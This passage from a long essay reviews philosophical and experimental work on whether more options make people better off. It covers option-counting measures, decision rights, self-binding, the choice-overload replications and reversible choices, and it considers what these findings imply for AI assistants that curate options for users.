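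Counting options gives an implausible result if the flat search turns up two identical studios, 1 and 2, and a house with a garden. Studio 1 alone ties with the house alone. If studio 2 is added to each, then by condition 3 a choice between the two identical studios offers as much freedom as a choice between a studio and the house. Almost nobody would accept this. The condition fails because how much an option adds depends on how similar it is to the options already there. Counting also leaves out the quality of the options, as empowerment does.

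Counting options also requires deciding what counts as one option. In Schmidt's example, César can choose between two bottles of wine and Tatiana between two large cellars. If a cellar counts as one option, each of them has two, though Tatiana plainly has more choice. The designers of an AI that counts states of the world make the same decision when they choose how finely to describe the world.

The theorem applies quite directly to the measures used in AI. In a fully predictable world, empowerment ranks situations in the same order as discrete choice, Franzmeyer and colleagues' count of reachable states. A designer who uses either measure in such a world has in effect accepted all three conditions, including the one that makes two identical studios as good as a studio and a house. This helps explain why the same problem appeared in Thorstad's Dreamland and in the switchboard of Ruiz-Serra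 and colleagues. Any measure that satisfies the three conditions will reward padding. Counting attainable goals, as Heitzig and Potham do, moves the problem to the list of goals, which can also contain near-duplicates.

One response is to bring back some information about what people might want. James Foster's *Notes on Effective Freedom* starts with a collection of rankings that a person might turn out to have. One menu offers more effective freedom than another if, under every ranking in the collection, it contains something that beats everything on the other menu. If the collection has just one ranking, only the best item on each menu counts. With a suitably wide collection, the method reproduces Pattanaik and Xu's count. With a collection between these extremes, a second identical studio adds nothing, because no plausible tenant prefers it to the first.

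Foster's method needs no probabilities and no guess about which ranking is this tenant's own, so it suits an assistant that knows tenants in general but not its user. Someone must still specify which rankings are plausible. Schmidt gets a similar result by counting every option but giving more weight to those that are valuable or lead to others. A fiftieth brand of bottled water then adds almost nothing, while being able to afford a car adds a lot.

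### Paying to stay in charge

Experimental evidence suggests that people value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) paired participants and gave one member of each pair, the principal, the right to choose a project that paid both. The principal also chose how much costly effort to put in, and more effort made success more likely. She could instead delegate both decisions to her partner, and she stated the lowest effort from the partner at which she would do so. At exactly that effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

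Each arrangement was in effect a gamble with known chances and payoffs. In a later part of the experiment, principals saw the same gambles with no decision attached and stated the certain amount of money each was worth to them. If they had cared only about the money, they would have valued the two gambles in each pair equally. On average, they valued the gamble that came with giving up control 16.7% more, so they required that much extra value to hand it over.

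An ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain the gap, because the same person priced both gambles. The gap is also large enough to outweigh a modest advantage in the quality of someone else's decisions. But participants paid to make the decision themselves, not to have more options, so the result favours an assistant that leaves decisions to its user more than one that keeps adding to her options. The result also shows what people want, which is evidence of benefit on a desire-based account of welfare but little evidence of whether control made them happier.

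### Options that harm people who never use them

The economist Thomas Schelling gave cases where an option hurts a person who chooses perfectly, because having it changes how other people behave. Suppose a company wants to cut pay by 10% but would accept a 5% cut to avoid a strike. If the union's members let their leader agree to 10%, the company can hold out for it, and the leader may then find that agreeing is better than striking. If they forbid him to go beyond 5%, the company has to settle for 5%. The leader does better with fewer options because the company responds to what he can concede.

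Threats work in a similar way. A threat to strike is more convincing when the leader can't call the strike off, and a threat against someone who can't comply is pointless. Gerald Dworkin's *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) extends Schelling's point to pressures outside negotiation. A night cashier, for example, is better off unable to open the safe. If he could open it, he would know to do so when a robber pointed a gun at him, and that would make him worth robbing. A user whose AI assistant could move all her savings in seconds would be in a similar position.

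Giving up an option can also create others. Schelling observed that companies value the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a borrower who was free not to repay. Likewise, a landlord who wants a tenant for a full year won't rent to someone who can't commit to staying that long. Signing the lease counts as a loss if we measure the tenant's options only one step ahead, so we have to measure further ahead to include the home that the lease makes available.

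The philosopher David Velleman considers a different kind of harm in *Against the Right to Die*. An invitation to dinner lets the guest accept or decline, but she can no longer be absent without having declined. If declining would cause offence, she may reasonably go to the dinner and wish that the host had never asked. This violates the assumption that new options leave the old ones as good as they were, because staying at home is worse after the invitation than it was before.

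Velleman applies this to assisted dying. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that patients are never wrong about whether death would be better for them. Once a patient has the option to die, her survival looks like her own decision, and others can ask her to justify it, which nobody expected of her before. A patient who depends on relatives may suspect that they find her care expensive and exhausting. If she can't give them reasons they accept, she may lose their respect, and their company may be most of what makes her life worth living. She could then be right to choose death, even though she would have been best off without the option.

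Sen's example of fasting rests on the same fact, that an outcome differs depending on what else the person could have chosen. Going without food is different for someone who could have eaten, just as staying alive is different for someone who could have chosen to die. Sen uses this fact to show that options have value, and Velleman uses it to show that they can do harm. Whether a given option is valuable or harmful depends on what rejecting it means to the person and to those around her.

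An essay published by BMJ takes the opposite view of the same case, arguing that the option of assisted dying is good even for people who don't want it, because knowing about it changes the character of the choices they have. Velleman doesn't estimate how many patients would feel pressed to justify themselves, and some may well feel reassured. But he does show that the harm can occur even if the patient makes no error.

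He also explains why asking first may not help. Asking someone whether she would like an invitation is awkward, and asking a student whether he would like to hear about remedial lessons already tells him that someone thinks he is behind. In such cases, the person who could make the offer has to decide alone whether to make it. An assistant that asks its user before adding each option would have the same problem.

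Velleman distinguishes two things people mean by valuing a patient's autonomy. One is respecting her capacity to decide, which limits how others may treat her. The other is treating her opportunities to decide as a good and giving her as many as possible. His argument counts only against the second, which is what an AI that maximises options would do.

### When parents decide whether a child lives

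Velleman reasons about what responsibility might do to people, and *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) examines its effects on bereaved parents. The researchers analysed 19 interviews with parents whose newborn babies had died after a decision to withdraw or limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, while doctors had made it in the ten French cases, as was usual in France. The researchers first contacted the parents two to three months after the death.

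The American parents expressed more grief than the French parents, and several blamed themselves. One said she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt. But both groups had mixed feelings about who should decide. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part but also wished they had not had to, while some of the French parents were relieved not to have decided but still resented being left out. Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening.

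The interviews can't show that the choice itself caused the difference. The French doctors gave parents less information, the American hospitals changed staff more often and gave less continuous support, and the two countries differ in how much people trust doctors. So Botti and colleagues then ran three experiments in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parents of a very ill premature baby called Julie.

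In the first, 177 students read one of three versions. Some chose whether to withdraw treatment. Others read that the doctors had decided to withdraw it after explaining both courses, and the rest read only about the doctors' decision. The main comparison left out students who chose to continue treatment, so that everyone in it had imagined the same death, but including them gave similar results. On a scale from 1 to 9, negative emotion averaged 7.35 among those who chose and 6.61 among those who knew the alternatives but had no say, an effect size *d* of about 0.46. Those who had no say and were not told the alternatives averaged 7.53, about the same as the choosers, so taking the decision away helped only when the doctors still explained it.

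The choosers felt worse even though they were more confident that the decision was right, so doubt probably doesn't explain their distress. They hated having to choose, rating it 1.60 out of 9. Yet they averaged only 2.74 when asked how much they would rather have left the decision to the doctors. This fits Bartling and colleagues' finding that people give up something they value to keep control.

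In a second experiment, in which the doctors continued treatment instead, negative emotion was again higher among choosers (6.97) than among those given no choice (6.25). This comparison is harder to interpret because most choosers, unlike those given no choice, had imagined withdrawing treatment and the baby dying as a result.

In the third experiment, some students heard a version of the story in which doctors told the parents that, in their opinion, the only option was to withdraw treatment. Among students who did not hear this, choosers again felt worse (7.42 against 6.40). Among those who did, the gap disappeared (6.81 against 6.89). The parents in the story still had the final say, but the doctors' advice took away some of the feeling of having caused the death. An adviser may therefore be able to relieve much of the burden of a choice without removing the choice.

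Imagining a dying baby for 15 minutes is very different from losing one, and neither the experiments nor the interviews followed people for years. Still, the two kinds of evidence support each other, because the interviews describe real grief and the experiments remove the differences between countries. Both are evidence against assuming that an outcome is equally good for a person whether or not she had to choose it. They are also evidence against assuming that choosing itself does no harm, since part of the distress came from having to decide.

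### Temptation and self-binding

An option can also do harm with no one else involved. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who in the morning wants a vegetarian lunch but knows that by lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. They value her menu as follows:

value(*A*) = max over *x* in *A* of [ *u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*) ] − max over *y* in *A* of *v*(*y*)

Here *u* is how she ranks meals when she can commit to one in advance, and *v* is how tempting each meal is when it is in front of her. Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 10 and *v* = 0, and the burger has *u* = 4 and *v* = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and a menu with only the burger is worth (4 + 3) − 3 = 4. If both are available, she eats the vegetarian dish, because its *u* + *v* is 10 and the burger's is 7. But the menu is worth only 10 − 3 = 7, because she has to resist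 the burger. She would therefore prefer a menu with only the vegetarian dish, even though she wouldn't eat the burger if both were available.

If the burger is more tempting, with *v* = 8, she gives in, because 4 + 8 is more than 10. The menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as if it had no vegetarian dish. With the weaker temptation, the assumption that choosing takes no effort fails. With the stronger one, she also fails to choose well by the standard she held that morning.

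The argument depends heavily on that standard. Earlier models treated the morning person and the lunchtime person as two selves with different preferences, so in those models removing the burger helps one at the expense of the other. Gul and Pesendorfer give her one stable set of preferences over menus, so removing the burger makes her better off without qualification. This will not convince someone who thinks the lunchtime craving reflects what she really enjoys and the morning plan reflects only what she thinks she ought to enjoy.

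Their model also leaves out the value of flexibility that Kreps's model captures. It assumes that a combination of two menus is never better than the better of the two, which rules out a diner who wants both fish and meat on the menu because she doesn't yet know her taste. Dekel and colleagues allow a person to value flexibility and still prefer commitment in some situations. Suppose that having to resist a burger would make a menu worth 3 less to the diner. A menu of fish, meat and burger is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 to her, which is still better than fish alone at 6. She would prefer a menu without the burger, but only if it kept the meat.

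Séverine Toussaert tested this kind of temptation in the laboratory by tempting participants to read a story while they worked at a tedious task. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred a menu without the story even though they expected to resist it. When some of these people had to face the temptation anyway, nearly all resisted. They wanted the story removed even though they could have ignored it, which contradicts free disposal.

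Deliberately removing one's own future options is called *self-binding*. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In a 2006 experiment, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 clients of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The clients could have left their money untouched without such an account, but 202 of them, about 28%, opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a comparison group.

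An AI that protects people's options has a problem when someone wants to limit her own future choices, because being able to do so is itself an option. Suppose a user asks her AI assistant to lock her savings for a year. Refusing would preserve her access to the money but deny her the option of locking it now, while agreeing would prevent her from withdrawing it next month. Someone has to decide whether her present request or her future access matters more, and counting the options in each case does not settle it.

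### How far the exceptions reach

Schmidt accepts that Dworkin's examples are real but denies that they show people have too much choice. Each example concerns one person who is worse off for a while, and a society can have good reason to expand choice even if some expansions go wrong, just as it can have good reason to strengthen the rule of law even if a police officer sometimes wishes to suspend it. If a particular option causes harm, he would deal with that option and leave the rest alone, since people's ability to buy cigarettes is not a reason to cut everyone's income.

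This is a good reply for governments, which make general rules. It is less helpful for an AI assistant, which adds or withholds particular options for particular people, because the exceptions occur in those individual cases. Offering more options might still be the best policy for an assistant that can't tell the cashier from an ordinary customer, but this justification weakens as the assistant gets better at telling them apart.

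Schmidt also argues that some restrictions give people more freedom over a lifetime. Smoking is an option today, but addiction and early death remove many more options later. An assistant that measured options over a whole life could therefore help its user avoid cigarettes without giving up its objective. But it would still give the cashier the combination to the safe unless it also took the robbers into account.

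## Do larger choice sets make people worse off?

The cashier, the patient and the diner in the last section were worse off because of particular facts about robbers, relatives and cravings. Choice overload would weaken the case for options more, because it doesn't depend on such facts. If it is real and common, an ordinary shopper can be worse off with a long menu of harmless things than with a short one. Free disposal would then fail in the everyday situations where an AI assistant would most often add options.

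### Jam, chocolate and pensions

Much of the interest in choice overload goes back to a study that the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale Californian grocery store, with 24 exotic jams on some days and six on others, and gave everyone who came up to it a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. About 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display, against 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, against 30% at the smaller one. For every 100 passers-by, that makes 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 purchases with the larger display and 40 × 0.30 = 12 with the smaller one.

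Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, prefer the figures per passer-by, because the people who stop at a big display may differ from those who stop at a small one. If 24 jams attract idle browsers who would never have bought any, the 3% purchase rate partly reflects who stopped. Counting everyone who walked past avoids this problem, and the share who bought jam is still more than six times higher for the small display.

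Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, describe a second experiment, in which Iyengar and Lepper offered people either six or 30 exotic chocolates. People offered 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it harder and more frustrating. They liked their chocolate less, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among people offered six. When participants could take their payment as money or a box of chocolates, 12% of those offered 30 took the chocolates, compared with 48% of those offered six. In another study by Iyengar and Lepper, people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

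Saving for retirement is a more important decision than choosing jam or chocolate. Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003) examined records of nearly 800,000 American employees whose employers offered a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan in which savers pick from a list of investment funds. Employees were more likely to join plans with a handful of funds than plans with ten or more. TIAA's *The Effects of Choice Proliferation on Retirement Savings Behavior* (2008) adds that as the number of funds rises, savers tend to avoid stocks and put their money into bond and money-market funds.

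A long menu may change what people choose as well as whether they choose. An experiment described by Columbia Business School suggests that long menus make people look for something simple, even if it is riskier. Participants chose from either 11 gambles on the roll of a die or three of those gambles. Ten of the 11 paid a different amount for each number rolled, and the other paid either $10 or nothing. This simple gamble was the riskiest, but people picked it more often from the long menu than from the short one.

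The retirement evidence is weaker than the jam study in one respect, because nobody assigned fund menus to companies at random. An employer that offers 40 funds may differ from one that offers five in ways that also affect who saves. Jiang and Huberman, in *Offering Versus Choice by 401(k) Plan Participants*, found that people who joined typically used three or four funds, whether their plan offered 4 or 59. These savers handled long menus by ignoring most of the funds, much as free disposal assumes. If long menus did harm, a large part of it would have fallen on the employees who never joined.

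### The repeats that failed

In 2008 Benjamin Scheibehenne reported a repeat of the jam study in an upscale German supermarket. The effect size (*d*, where positive values mean overload) was 0.77 among 249 shoppers in the original study and 0.02 among 504 in the German one. Rainer Greifeneder repeated the chocolate study and found no difference between the short and long menus, and Scheibehenne's version with jelly beans also failed to reproduce the original result. The experimenters pointed to small differences in culture and procedure as possible explanations. But Scheibehenne and colleagues later ran closely matched experiments in Germany and the United States and found no difference between the countries.

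They then pooled every experiment they could find, including unpublished ones, for a total of 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The short menus had seven items on average and the long ones had 34. The mean effect size (*d*) was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. With an effect that size, a random person with the short menu does better than a random person with the long one about 50.6% of the time.

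Two patterns suggest that the early results overstated the effect. Published experiments showed more overload than unpublished ones, by about 0.27, and the effect shrank by about 0.05 with each later year of publication. The size of the larger menu made no detectable difference, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the hypothesis, since if 30 items are too many, 60 should be worse. In real shops, sales sometimes rose when retailers cut their ranges, but in many cases they fell or stayed the same.

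### What an average of zero can hide

The experiments' results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.12, a standard deviation of about 0.35. If those effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.02, about 30% of settings have an overload effect above 0.2, and about 26% have an effect at least that large in favour of longer menus. Someone designing a menu therefore can't tell from the average whether a longer one would help or hurt in their setting.

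Much of this spread may come from a few extreme studies. When the researchers removed the six highest and six lowest results, most of the excess disagreement disappeared and the mean stayed near zero. But removing both ends of any set of numbers makes the rest look more alike, so this doesn't show that the extremes were flukes.

Some experiments found opposite effects within a single design. The table gives effect sizes from the pooled data, with positive numbers again meaning overload.

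| What people chose | Easier condition | *d* | Harder condition | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils | One attribute described | −0.12 | Six attributes described | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Four attributes described | −0.28 | Nine attributes described | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | Chooser has an ideal in mind | −0.36 | Chooser has no ideal in mind | 0.72 |
| Coffee | Chooser knows the field | 0.09 | Chooser doesn't | 0.64 |
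| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

Averaging the chocolate results for people with and without an ideal in mind gives 0.18, which is wrong for both groups. People who knew what they wanted did better with the longer menu, presumably because it was more likely to include it.

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, tried to sort such results into a system. They analysed 99 observations covering 7,202 people and identified four factors that make overload more likely:

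- The options are complex, for example because each is better in some respects and none is clearly best.
- The task is difficult, for example because time is short.
- The chooser is unsure what she wants.
- The chooser mainly wants to save effort.

The overall effect of menu size was statistically significant once they took these factors into account. The factors describe the flat-hunter from the first section well. She is new to the city, her job starts soon, and each of the 200 flats offers a different trade-off between rent, light and travel time. Someone replacing a lost copy of a favourite book knows exactly what she wants, so she could face a list of thousands without trouble.

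Chernev and colleagues also concluded that four measures of overload were interchangeable: satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and willingness to switch to something else. In *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, McShane and Böckenholt (2017) reached a different view, although Böckenholt had worked on both papers. Using a statistical model that accounts for similarities among results from the same paper or the same participants, they found that overload varied substantially with the measure as well as with the four factors, and that the measure and the factors might interact. If so, a larger choice set could raise regret without lowering satisfaction, and whether it made people worse off would depend on the measure, even within one experiment.

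### Why the four factors need fresh tests

Researchers who search finished studies for a factor that separates the successes from the failures will usually find one. If 20 candidate factors have no real influence and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Studies also differ in many ways at once. If the experiments that hurried people also used unusual products, pooling the results can't show which difference mattered.

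Some of the evidence is better than this suggests. In the pencil experiment, for instance, the researchers varied the number of attributes within one design, so differences between laboratories can't explain the result. But many of these experiments were tiny. The estimate of 1.21 for chocolates under time pressure came from 21 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.2.

A plausible factor can also fail when tested. Psychologists call people *maximisers* if they search for the best option and *satisficers* if they stop at one that is good enough. Maximisers want large menus, struggle to commit and are often less satisfied with what they choose, so they should suffer more from overload. Yet researchers tested for this difference in four sets of experiments, all included in the pooled data, and couldn't establish it. The four factors that Chernev and colleagues identified should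 be tested too, preferably in preregistered experiments that randomise both menu length and the factor being tested.

Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons raised a more basic doubt in 2014 using *p-curve*, a method they had devised to correct for publication bias. A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when that probability is below 0.05. If there is no effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so about a fifth of them fall below 0.01. If there is a real effect, a larger share of them fall close to zero.

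Simonsohn and his co-authors divided the studies that Scheibehenne and colleagues had pooled according to whether more choice seemed good or bad. Of the 31 results on the "good" side, seven were significant, four of them with p-values below 0.01. Of the 23 on the "bad" side, 13 were significant, but only two of those had p-values below 0.01, about what luck and selective publication would produce. The corrected estimate of the harm was 0.07, but it was imprecise because there were so few results, and the data were compatible with effects in either direction that were large enough to matter. The researchers therefore saw little point in refining the conditions for overload until someone had shown, with large samples, that the original demonstrations could be repeated.

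*On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (2025) has since recommended against using p-curve's tests. A reply on Data Colada, the blog of p-curve's inventors, acknowledges that the method can behave oddly. P-curve ignores a study with a p-value of 0.054, but it would count a slightly stronger result of 0.049 and treat it as weakening the overall case. The critique concerns p-curve's tests of whether a set of studies contains real evidence. The work on choice overload used p-curve to estimate the size of an effect, so the objections may not fully apply. However, that work's conclusion rests on only 13 p-values, so it was uncertain even before the critique.

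### A best size that moves

Nearly everyone prefers two options to one, so if large choice sets make people worse off, satisfaction must rise with the number of options and then fall. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, argue that this pattern explains the conflicting findings on choice overload, provided that satisfaction peaks at different numbers of options for different people and tasks.

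Suppose satisfaction is 10 at the best menu size and drops by one point for every five items above or below it. A researcher compares a menu of six items with one of 24. If the best size is 10, people rate the short menu 9.2 and the long one 7.2, and the researcher reports choice overload. If the best size is 20, the ratings are reversed and the researcher reports that more choice is better. If the best size is 15, both menus score 8.2 and menu size appears to have no effect. In all three cases, people would rate a menu of 60 items at 2 or lower.

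Changing the steepness of the curve wouldn't produce this conflict. If the best size stays at 10 but satisfaction falls twice as fast, the gap between the two menus doubles from two points to four, and people are still more satisfied with the short menu. Zhang and Xu prove that a certain pattern of disagreement among two-menu experiments can arise only if satisfaction rises and then falls as menus grow, and if the peak moves substantially. They find that pattern in the published results and conclude that choice overload exists. Familiarity probably moves the peak toward larger menus, because people who know the products can compare more of them before they tire, and time pressure probably moves it toward smaller ones.

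This would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no curve when they plotted all 63 conditions together, since many curves with different peaks can look flat when combined. But the inference is indirect, because the experiments behind it compared only two set sizes each. Experiments with more sizes give mixed results. IESE, a Spanish business school, summarises one in which satisfaction was highest for medium-sized sets, and notes that most earlier work had compared one to six options with 25 or more. When Lindkvist and Luke tested 16 different numbers of charities in 2022, the number had no significant effect on whether people donated.

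If the peak does move, no fixed rule such as "show six" can be right for everyone. Hollingworth and Barker's *New frontiers* describes a 2008 study of older adults that covered choices about health care and everyday purchases, including flats. Older people wanted about half as many options as younger ones, and people over 80 wanted fewer still.

### Testing against the right benchmark

Dean and colleagues think most experiments would miss choice overload even where it occurs. Researchers usually test whether people walk away more often from a long menu than from a short one. But a long menu is more likely to contain something a person wants, so without overload people should walk away from it less often, and the usual test doesn't account for this.

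In the jam study, 12% of passers-by bought from the display of six jams. If tastes for different jams are independent, each jam must have appealed to about 2% of people. The chance that at least one of 24 jams appeals to a given person is then 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38%. If the large display had sold jam to 20% of passers-by, most researchers would have counted that as evidence that more choice helps, even though it is only about half of the expected 38%. The 38% is probably too high, because someone who likes one exotic jam is likely to enjoy others.

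A second example avoids that assumption. Suppose 20% of shoppers buy when any one of three jams is offered alone, and 40% buy when any two are offered. No shopper can want more than one of the jams, because any overlap would have brought the figure for two below 40%. So 60% should buy when all three are offered. If only 50% do, some people who would have bought from a smaller selection now buy nothing, even though total sales rose from 40% to 50%.

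Dean and colleagues based an experiment on this logic. They gave 1,832 people ten menus each, all with a guaranteed $3.50 as the default. The alternatives were amounts of money written out as sums in words, which took effort to work out. One menu contained all 12 alternatives, and the other nine contained one or two. On average, people kept the default more often with the short menus than with the long one, so the usual comparison would have found no overload. But for 15 of the 78 possible short menus, people kept the default significantly less often than with the full list, which shouldn't happen if adding alternatives only helps. The pattern held in a test that allows for the risk of picking out a few low numbers by chance, and it appeared even between menus with one alternative and menus with two.

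This is some of the best evidence that overload is real, at least in that longer menus drive some people back to the default. But the task was mental arithmetic for small sums, and the evidence doesn't show how satisfied anyone was. Keeping the default may also be sensible. *Rational Choice Overload* (de Lara and Dean, 2024) shows that if each item takes the same effort to inspect, and a person knows how good the items tend to be, she will never choose the default more often from a longer menu. She may do so if she has to learn how good the items tend to be, if each item is more tiring to inspect than the last, or if she must decide how to search before she starts. Someone who keeps the default for these reasons hasn't made a mistake, but she still goes without something she might have taken from a shorter menu.

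### Too few options or too many?

Recent work has paid more attention to *choice deprivation*, which means having fewer options than one wants. *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which more than 2,248 people each received £2.50 in real money that they could give to British charities. They gave £1.59 on average. Those who could split their money among several charities gave £0.23 more than those who had to pick one. Offering a longer list raised donations by only about £0.04 but made donors more satisfied.

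The longer list also made the decision feel harder and increased regret. It led more people to avoid deciding when they could choose only one charity, but not when they could divide £2.50 among several. The harm may therefore come less from seeing many options than from having to reject all but one, as the flat-hunter must. Yeganloo and colleagues say they hadn't registered choice deprivation as a hypothesis, so their reading of the results needs a new test, as do Chernev and colleagues' factors.

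Other charity studies they review had mixed results. On an Indonesian donation website, gifts were largest when donors saw three people in need, smaller with eight and smaller again with ten. Those appeals came with photographs and personal stories, which take longer to absorb than a name on a list. In *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues treat overload as established and focus on when it occurs. That seems too confident given the failed replications, though Dean and colleagues' experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that overload never occurs.

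Laboratory studies can show that a large choice set can do harm, but not how often people have more choice than they want. Elena Reutskaja, Nathan Cheek, Sheena Iyengar and Barry Schwartz surveyed 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States about six areas of life. Iyengar's jam study and Schwartz's book *The Paradox of Choice* had done much to make choice overload famous. According to IESE, where Reutskaja works, the survey results suggest that people have overstated the problem of too much choice. In most areas of life in most of the countries, people more often reported having too little. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, Russians reported having too much only 6% of the time and Indians 5%. Americans commonly reported too much choice, but in large numbers only for soft drinks and homes.

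Having too little choice was also associated with a bigger drop in satisfaction than having too much. This doesn't prove that having few options causes dissatisfaction, because people with few options often have poor ones as well. Wanting more choice also doesn't show that more would help, since the larger jam display attracted more people too. On a desire-based account of welfare, though, the survey is direct evidence that most people lack something they want. It also helps correct a literature that has mostly studied shoppers with plenty of options. An AI that gave more options to a tenant with two places to choose from would be doing something quite different from one that added a 201st listing for the flat-hunter.

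### Options available and options displayed

In the jam study, the coupon was good for any of the brand's jams, whichever display the shopper had seen. Iyengar and Lepper therefore changed what shoppers saw more than what they could buy. An AI assistant can likewise show the flat-hunter six flats while leaving all 200 open to her. If long displays cause the harm, the assistant can avoid it without removing any of her options.

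Two of the AI measures described earlier rank the jam displays differently. Empowerment is higher with the large display, because a shopper who can take any one of 24 jams or none has log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits, compared with 2.8 bits for six jams. Effective empowerment, which reflects what people actually do, is higher with the small display. If we assume that every passer-by buys at the rates found in the study and that purchases are spread evenly over the jams, the small display scores about 0.84 bits and the large one about 0.21. An assistant trained on effective empowerment would have some reason to shorten a display that makes people walk away. It would be less sensitive to the chocolate result, where people chose something but enjoyed it less.

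An option that isn't displayed remains available only if the person knows it exists and can get to it easily. Flats behind a button marked "194 more flats" meet this condition. If the assistant would reveal a flat only when asked for it by address, that flat is no longer available, even if a formal measure still counted it as reachable.

Whoever writes the shortlist makes much of the decision. Choosing one flat from 200 takes 7.6 bits, and cutting the list to six accounts for 5.1 of them, so if the woman never looks beyond the shortlist, the assistant has done about two-thirds of the choosing. If it ranks flats exactly as she would, she loses nothing, because the best of the 200 is on the list. If it picks six at random, the best of them is on average 0.14 worse than the best of the 200, on the first section's scale from 0 to 1. If it picks the six worst for her, perhaps because their landlords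 pay the highest commission, the best of them scores only 0.03. She can choose freely among six flats in every case, so counting the flats or the bits would not reveal a bad shortlist.

An honest assistant can mislead her too. In Li and colleagues' tests, language models often relied on preferences that the user had outgrown. A shortlist built on such a preference leaves out the flats that might have made her notice the change, and her choice from the six then looks like confirmation that the assistant was right. So it may be worth including an occasional flat from outside the predicted range.

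Shortening the list may have a drawback, and there are other remedies. IESE Insight, the school's magazine, reports research linking shoppers' satisfaction to their sense of autonomy, and warns that many of the usual cures for overload undermine that sense by steering attention towards a few products. Several of the conditions in the pooled experiments concern how options are presented, which an assistant can change without hiding anything. In one study of coffee, a larger range lowered satisfaction only when it wasn't sorted into categories, and in the pencil experiment the problem appeared when each pencil had six attributes but not when it had one. An assistant could group the 200 flats by neighbourhood, show only rent and travel time at first, and tell her that she has until Friday. It would still be choosing the headings, but she could see them and ask for different ones.

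The variety of a list matters as well as its length. Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Victor Mejía, which distinguishes how many items people think they have from how different those items feel. An increase from five items to ten is easier to notice than one from 150 to 160. Six clearly different kinds of flat might therefore give the woman a better sense of what the city offers than 60 studios would, and the assistant would learn more about her taste from her reactions.

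How much of this work to hand over may depend on whether the person enjoys choosing. Hollingworth and Barker report the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's suggestion that wide menus suit enjoyable purchases, while defaults or personalised algorithms suit dull or difficult ones. Choosing a home is both enjoyable and difficult, and people differ in which they feel more. The assistant can let the flat-hunter decide how much to hand over by letting her set the length of the list.

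## Are people less satisfied with choices they can reverse?

The flat-hunter can choose between two leases at the same rent, one with a break clause and one that binds her for three years. Reading a list of 200 flats takes time, but a break clause seems to take none, since she can sign the lease, move in and forget the clause is there. If the clause still makes her like her home less, free disposal fails even for an option she never has to use. An AI that kept people's decisions reversible would then make them less satisfied with what they chose.

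### Two prints and a chance to swap

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested this by teaching a photography course. They lent cameras to 64 Harvard students and asked each to take 12 pictures that meant something to them. Each student printed two of the pictures in a darkroom and rated, on a 17-point scale, how much they preferred one print to the other. The experimenter then said each student had to give up one print, which the project's headquarters in England would keep.

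Some students were told that their choice was final because the print they gave up would be sent away immediately. Others were told that it would stay for five days, that they could swap it for the one they had kept, and that the experimenter would phone on the fourth day to ask if they wanted to. About three days after choosing, students rated both prints again. Liking for the kept print, relative to the one given up, had increased more among students whose choice was final than among those who could still swap. Among these 25 students, the effect was a correlation of 0.45, or a *d* of about 1.0. Another 30 students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

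The students who lived with their choice didn't seem to notice the effect either. Both groups were about equally glad to be in their condition. When they rated the prints again, at least four days after the chance to swap had ended, their preferences had hardly changed. So if a break clause made people like their choice less, they might not like it more once the clause lapsed after six months. However, the difference between the groups at this later rating narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

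The photography students knew before they chose whether they could swap, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert's second experiment removed this possibility. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and chose between their third and fourth favourites as a gift. They learned only afterwards whether they could exchange it during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, 29 of the students ranked the posters again. Those who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before, while those who could did not. The correlation was 0.37, or a *d* of about 0.8. The other 31 students made predictions instead, and again they expected no difference.

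Finally, 89 students read a description of the poster experiment and said which version they would rather take part in. The version with exchanges was the choice of 66.3%, compared with about half if they had been indifferent, and 84.3% thought the average student would choose it.

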